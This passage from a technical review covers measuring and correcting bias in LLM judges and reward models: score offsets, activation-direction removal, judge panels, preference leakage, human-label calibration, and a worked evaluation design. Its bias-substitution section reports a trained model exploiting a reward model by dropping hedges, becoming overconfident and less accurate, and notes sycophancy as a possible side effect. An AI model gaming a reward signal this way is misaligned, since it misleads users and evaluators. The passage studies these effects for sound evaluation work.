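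The correction adds an offset Δ to all of Gemma's scores to bring the average of σ(Gemma's score + Δ − GPT-4o-mini's score) as close as possible to 42%. Zhu and colleagues used the adjusted scores to relabel 20,000 pairs of answers and trained the reward model on the new labels. The table shows the mismatch and the accuracy on RM-Bench, a test whose right and wrong answers differ only subtly.

| Skywork reward model | Mismatch | RM-Bench, chat | RM-Bench, average |
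|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.639 | 68.7 | 69.9 |
| Trained on relabelled pairs | 0.03 | 73.9 | 71.5 |
| Trained on 55,000 real Arena votes | 0.459 | 56.9 | 60.4 |

Training on the same 20,000 pairs with unadjusted labels changed almost nothing, so the gain came from the offset. A reward model that started with a mismatch of only 0.162 didn't improve.

A single offset per model corrects the average but not the shape of the distribution. Suppose two models are equally good on every prompt, but the judge gives one of them 2 extra points on half the prompts. Subtracting 1 point from all of that model's scores brings the predicted win rate to exactly 50%. But this also gives its scores a false low tail, because the model now trails by 1 point on the prompts the judge had scored correctly, while still leading by 1 point on the rest.

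In practice, biases vary by prompt. For the Gemma model, the mismatch was 0.322 on mathematics and reasoning but 0.894 on factual questions. Fitting a separate offset for each of six categories raised the RM-Bench average by a further 0.9 points, though it can't correct variation within a category.

The method also needs a human rating for the overrated model. Base models and intermediate checkpoints rarely have one, and if both variants had ratings, the evaluator would already know which one people prefer on average. The retrained judge may be more useful than the offset, since its scores also matched Elo ratings more closely on two language models not used in the correction, but nobody has tested it on base-model text.

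Some prompted judges have the same bias. In a smaller test, Zhu and colleagues had judges choose between Gemma and the much stronger DeepSeek-V3 on 1,000 prompts. A judge fine-tuned on preference data chose Gemma 66% of the time. Two judges trained to reason, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B, chose it 21% and 23% of the time, close to what the Elo ratings predict. DeepSeek-R1 is closely related to DeepSeek-V3, but Qwen3-8B isn't, so a bias toward related models is unlikely to explain both results.

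### Removing a feature from the judge

If the evaluator knows which feature a judge wrongly rewards, another option is to delete that feature from the judge's internal state. Fein and colleagues did this for length. They averaged a judge's states at the end of verbose correct answers to maths questions, did the same for concise correct answers, and took the difference between the two averages. Scaled to length 1, this difference is a direction p that represents verbosity. They then removed the part of each state h that lies along p before computing the score:

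h′ = h − (p · h)p

The removal doesn't require retraining the judge. Before it, one Llama-based judge picked the correct answer over a wrong one 81% of the time when the correct answer was concise, but only 56% when it was verbose. Its developers had trained it not to reward length, and it ended up penalising length. After the removal, the figures were 82% and 76%. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 across five judges fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

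A length correction should be tested on answers to the same prompt. An earlier method by Huang and colleagues fits one curve of score against length across all prompts. On AlpacaEval, it cut the average size of the pooled correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037, but the correlation among answers to the same prompt rose from 0.10 to 0.12. Removing the direction reduced this within-prompt correlation to 0.04.

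The same technique nearly eliminated the judges' penalty for hedging. Without it, starting a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. The technique failed for sycophancy. On one group of tasks, it reduced how often a judge sided with a user's wrong answer from 36.5% to 16.0%, but it also reduced how often the judge accepted a user's right answer after being wrong itself, from 57.0% to 16.8%.

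Nobody has shown that this correction works for model style, the feature most relevant to related judges. Fein and colleagues argue that style is too entangled with content for a single direction to capture. They tested how well a linear classifier could detect style in the judges' states but didn't remove style from the scores, so their argument still lacks a direct test.

Developers can also retrain the judge. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, trained judges to reject answers that contained a misleading feature, such as confident wording or invented citations. This reduced the biases and largely preserved accuracy. Their benchmark covers 12 kinds of bias, but not favouring a model family.

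### When one bias replaces another

Removing one bias can make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a Skywork reward model with a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. The table compares the runs with penalties of 0 and 8 points.

| | No penalty | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
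| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model also became more confident and less accurate. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so reinforcement learning alone wasn't the cause. A likely explanation is that hedging makes answers longer and reward models score it lower, so dropping the hedges both reduced the penalty and raised the reward model's score. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so testing only those would have missed the decline.

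Correcting one bias can worsen another because the features involved are correlated. Among 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. Penalizing length could therefore encourage flattery.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no statistic computed on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or overcorrects, even if the true quality of every answer is known. The outcome depends on which answers a model gives once it optimises the corrected score, and the fixed set may not contain them. None of the 30 published mitigation studies they surveyed reported enough evidence to show that a bias had been removed rather than shifted.

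The theorem concerns optimisation, so it matters less to an evaluator who only scores finished models. It becomes important as soon as someone uses the corrected score to choose a checkpoint or train the next version. Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimising against the corrected judge, by best-of-n or a short training run, starting from at least two models of different lineages. The developer should then measure true quality as well as length, confidence and sycophancy.

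### Panels of judges

Adding judges avoids having to edit any of them, but it helps less than the number of judges suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine leading language models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Each question had labels from 100 people. Kohli recorded where each judge disagreed with the human majority and calculated the average correlation φ between the judges' errors. A standard formula from survey statistics then gives the number of independent judges that would carry the same information as k correlated ones:

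effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9 / 4.13, or 2.18, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

Some of these shared errors may not be real errors, because people disagreed about many of the questions. But even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes. On RewardBench, where judges choose between two answers, the panel was worth 1.99 votes. Its majority was right on 92.7% of those pairs, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge, but an evaluator needs correct labels to know which judge is best.

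Choosing judges from different families didn't solve the problem. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60, and a panel of the best judge from each of the seven families was equivalent to only 1.93 independent votes. Weighting the judges by accuracy hardly helped either.

Using judges from different model families still helps limit family favouritism. If one of four judges adds 6.7 points to its own family's win rate, averaging the four equally reduces that bias to about 1.7 points, and excluding that judge removes it. Awuni and colleagues found that panel composition changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes relative to a panel balanced across families. Even their full panel of four judges matched the human verdict on only 57.1% of pairs, compared with 42.1% for always giving the most common verdict.

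### Attempts to correct preference leakage

Li and colleagues tested corrections for a judge that favours models trained on its own output. They had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers that also had human verdicts. One answer in each pair came from a model related to GPT-4, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. They measured error bias, which is the share of the related model's losses that GPT-4 wrongly counted as wins, minus the share of its wins that GPT-4 wrongly counted as losses.

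| Correction | Error bias |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Instructions to avoid the bias | 18.3 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing the answers | 18.7 |
| Automatic calibration | 20.7 |
| Contextual calibration with a held-out set | 7.3 |

Contextual calibration, which estimates the bias from separate data and then adjusts the judge's output, was the only method that made a large difference. Paraphrasing didn't help, although rewriting answers to remove style had roughly halved the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini in another experiment in the same study. The two experiments used different data and measures, so rewriting isn't a dependable remedy.

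An error bias of zero doesn't guarantee that the judge is fair either. If the related model usually loses badly but wins narrowly, an unbiased judge will make more mistakes on that model's wins than on its losses, so the judge's error bias will be negative. The remaining 7.3 could therefore understate the favouritism.

### Adding a small set of human labels

People can correct a judge's average without anyone having to know what caused its bias. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines many judge verdicts with a few human ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes its use for prompted judges, and *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends it to evaluating rankings. The estimate for a win rate is

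human average + λ × (judge's average on unlabelled prompts − judge's average on labelled prompts)

where the human average comes from the labelled prompts. The original method sets the weight λ to 1, and a later version chooses it from the data to make the estimate as precise as possible.

Suppose a judge compares a tuned model with a supervised one on 2,000 prompts and prefers the tuned model on 70%. On another 200 prompts, people and the judge both give verdicts. People prefer the tuned model on 120 of them (60%), the judge prefers it on 142 (71%), and both prefer it on 112. With λ = 1, the estimate is 60 + (70 − 71) = 59%.

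With N unlabelled and n labelled prompts, the standard error is

√[λ² Var(judge) / N + Var(human − λ × judge) / n]

| Method | Win rate | Standard error | Human labels needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 70% | 1.0 points | – |
| People alone | 60% | 3.5 points | 200 |
| Combined, λ = 1 | 59% | 3.2 points | 241 |
| Combined, λ = 0.59 | 59% | 2.8 points | about 300 |

The judge's own estimate has the smallest standard error, but it is about 10 points too high. The combined estimate corrects this and is somewhat more precise than human labels alone.

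How much labelling this saves depends on ρ, the correlation between human and judge verdicts on individual prompts. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, the variance can't fall below 1 − ρ² times its value with human verdicts alone. In the example ρ is 0.60, so the judge can save at most 36% of the labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a more general limit: if the judge is no more capable than the model under test, no such correction can save more than half the labels. In their experiments, the savings were smaller still. Their limit doesn't apply when the judge is much stronger than the model, as it may be for a small open variant, but the limit set by ρ still does.

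An alternative is to model the judge's errors explicitly, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) does with true and false positive rates. In the example, the judge prefers the tuned model on 93.3% of the pairs where people do and on 37.5% of the rest. The simplest correction estimates that people prefer the tuned model on (70 − 37.5) / (93.3 − 37.5) = 58% of pairs.

Both approaches require a random sample of labelled prompts. Labelling only the prompts on which judges disagree would bias the result. Each pair of variants also needs its own labels, because a judge may be unbiased between a base model and a supervised model but overrate the tuned model.

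### A worked design

Suppose a team is comparing three variants of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to learn whether each training stage improved the answers its users get, and whether reinforcement learning made very bad answers rarer. The supervised model learned partly from GPT-4o's answers, and the reinforcement-tuned model trained against a Llama-based reward model. The numbers below are illustrative.

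The team collects 1,000 user requests, at most one per user, that are newer than all the training data. It uses another 100 requests to choose worked examples for the base model's prompt. It also runs the supervised model with those examples instead of its chat template, to see how much format alone changes the scores. The token limit is 2,000 for every model, and the team cuts off the base model's output where it starts inventing a new question. The team keeps empty and unfinished answers in the data.

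Each variant answers every prompt eight times at the same temperature, and the supervised model gives eight more answers per prompt as a reference set, for a total of 32,000 answers. Eight answers per prompt are enough to tell random failures from consistent ones and to estimate best-of-4. The team also does a smaller run at each variant's recommended temperature.

The main judges are two reward models, one built on Qwen and one on Gemma, and a prompted judge from a company other than OpenAI or Meta. The team checks who wrote and labelled the reward models' preference data and rejects any model whose data GPT-4o wrote or labelled. To limit the cost, the team shows the prompted judge only one randomly chosen pair per prompt, in both orders. If the three judges' errors are as correlated as in Kohli's panel, their votes are equivalent to about 1.7 independent votes. The team also scores everything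 with the training judge, but reports those scores separately as a measure of inflation.

The team uses the eight reference answers to each prompt to convert each reward model's scores into reference quantiles, rather than pooling raw scores. It also keeps the raw score differences between variants on each prompt, divided by a single standard deviation for the whole reward model, to show how bad the failures are.

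The main statistic is the win rate of the supervised model against the base model and of the tuned model against the supervised one. The team chooses this statistic before seeing any scores and computes its confidence intervals by resampling whole prompts. To measure bad answers, the team counts how often an answer scores below all eight reference answers. This should happen for one in nine fresh answers from the supervised model, or 11%, so the team can check the procedure on that model's own test answers. A figure of 5% for the tuned model would suggest that it gives fewer answers that the judge scores as bad.

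People then compare one random answer from each variant on 300 randomly chosen prompts, which gives 600 pairs for the two comparisons. Two annotators judge each pair without knowing which variants wrote the answers, and a third settles disagreements. The annotators give an overall preference without a rubric and mark any answer they consider unacceptable. The team separately reads the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring answers from each variant, but excludes them from the estimate because they aren't a random sample.

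As a final check, the team has each held-out reward model pick the best of the supervised model's eight answers, then compares the chosen answers with the average answer for correctness, length, stated confidence and agreement with the user. If the chosen answers are longer and more confident but not correct more often, the reward model is probably rewarding those traits instead of correctness.

The results for the tuned model against the supervised one might look like this:

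| Source | Tuned model's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training judge, all prompts | 79% |
| Held-out judges, 700 unlabelled prompts | 68% |
| Held-out judges, 300 labelled prompts | 69% |
| People, 300 labelled prompts | 57% |

With λ = 0.5, the combined estimate is 57 + 0.5 × (68 − 69) = 56.5%. If the judges' scores correlate with people's judgments as in the earlier example, the standard error is about 2.5 points and the 95% interval runs from 52% to 61%. The tuned model is probably better, but its lead over an even split is 6.5 points, rather than the 29 estimated with the training judge or the 18 with the held-out judges. The human labels are less useful for rare failures. If people call 12 of the tuned model's 300 answers unacceptable and 18 of the supervised model's, the difference could easily be due to chance.

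The published report should disclose:

- the parent model and training data of every variant and judge, with unknown sources marked as unknown;
- every use of a judge in training, in filtering data or in choosing a checkpoint;
- the prompts, chat templates, worked examples, stopping rules, token limits and temperatures, and how many answers were empty or unfinished;
- each judge's results separately, including any judge that the team tried and dropped;
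- the scores before and after any correction;
- the statistics chosen in advance and the number of tests;
- the annotators' instructions, how often they agreed, and their individual verdicts.
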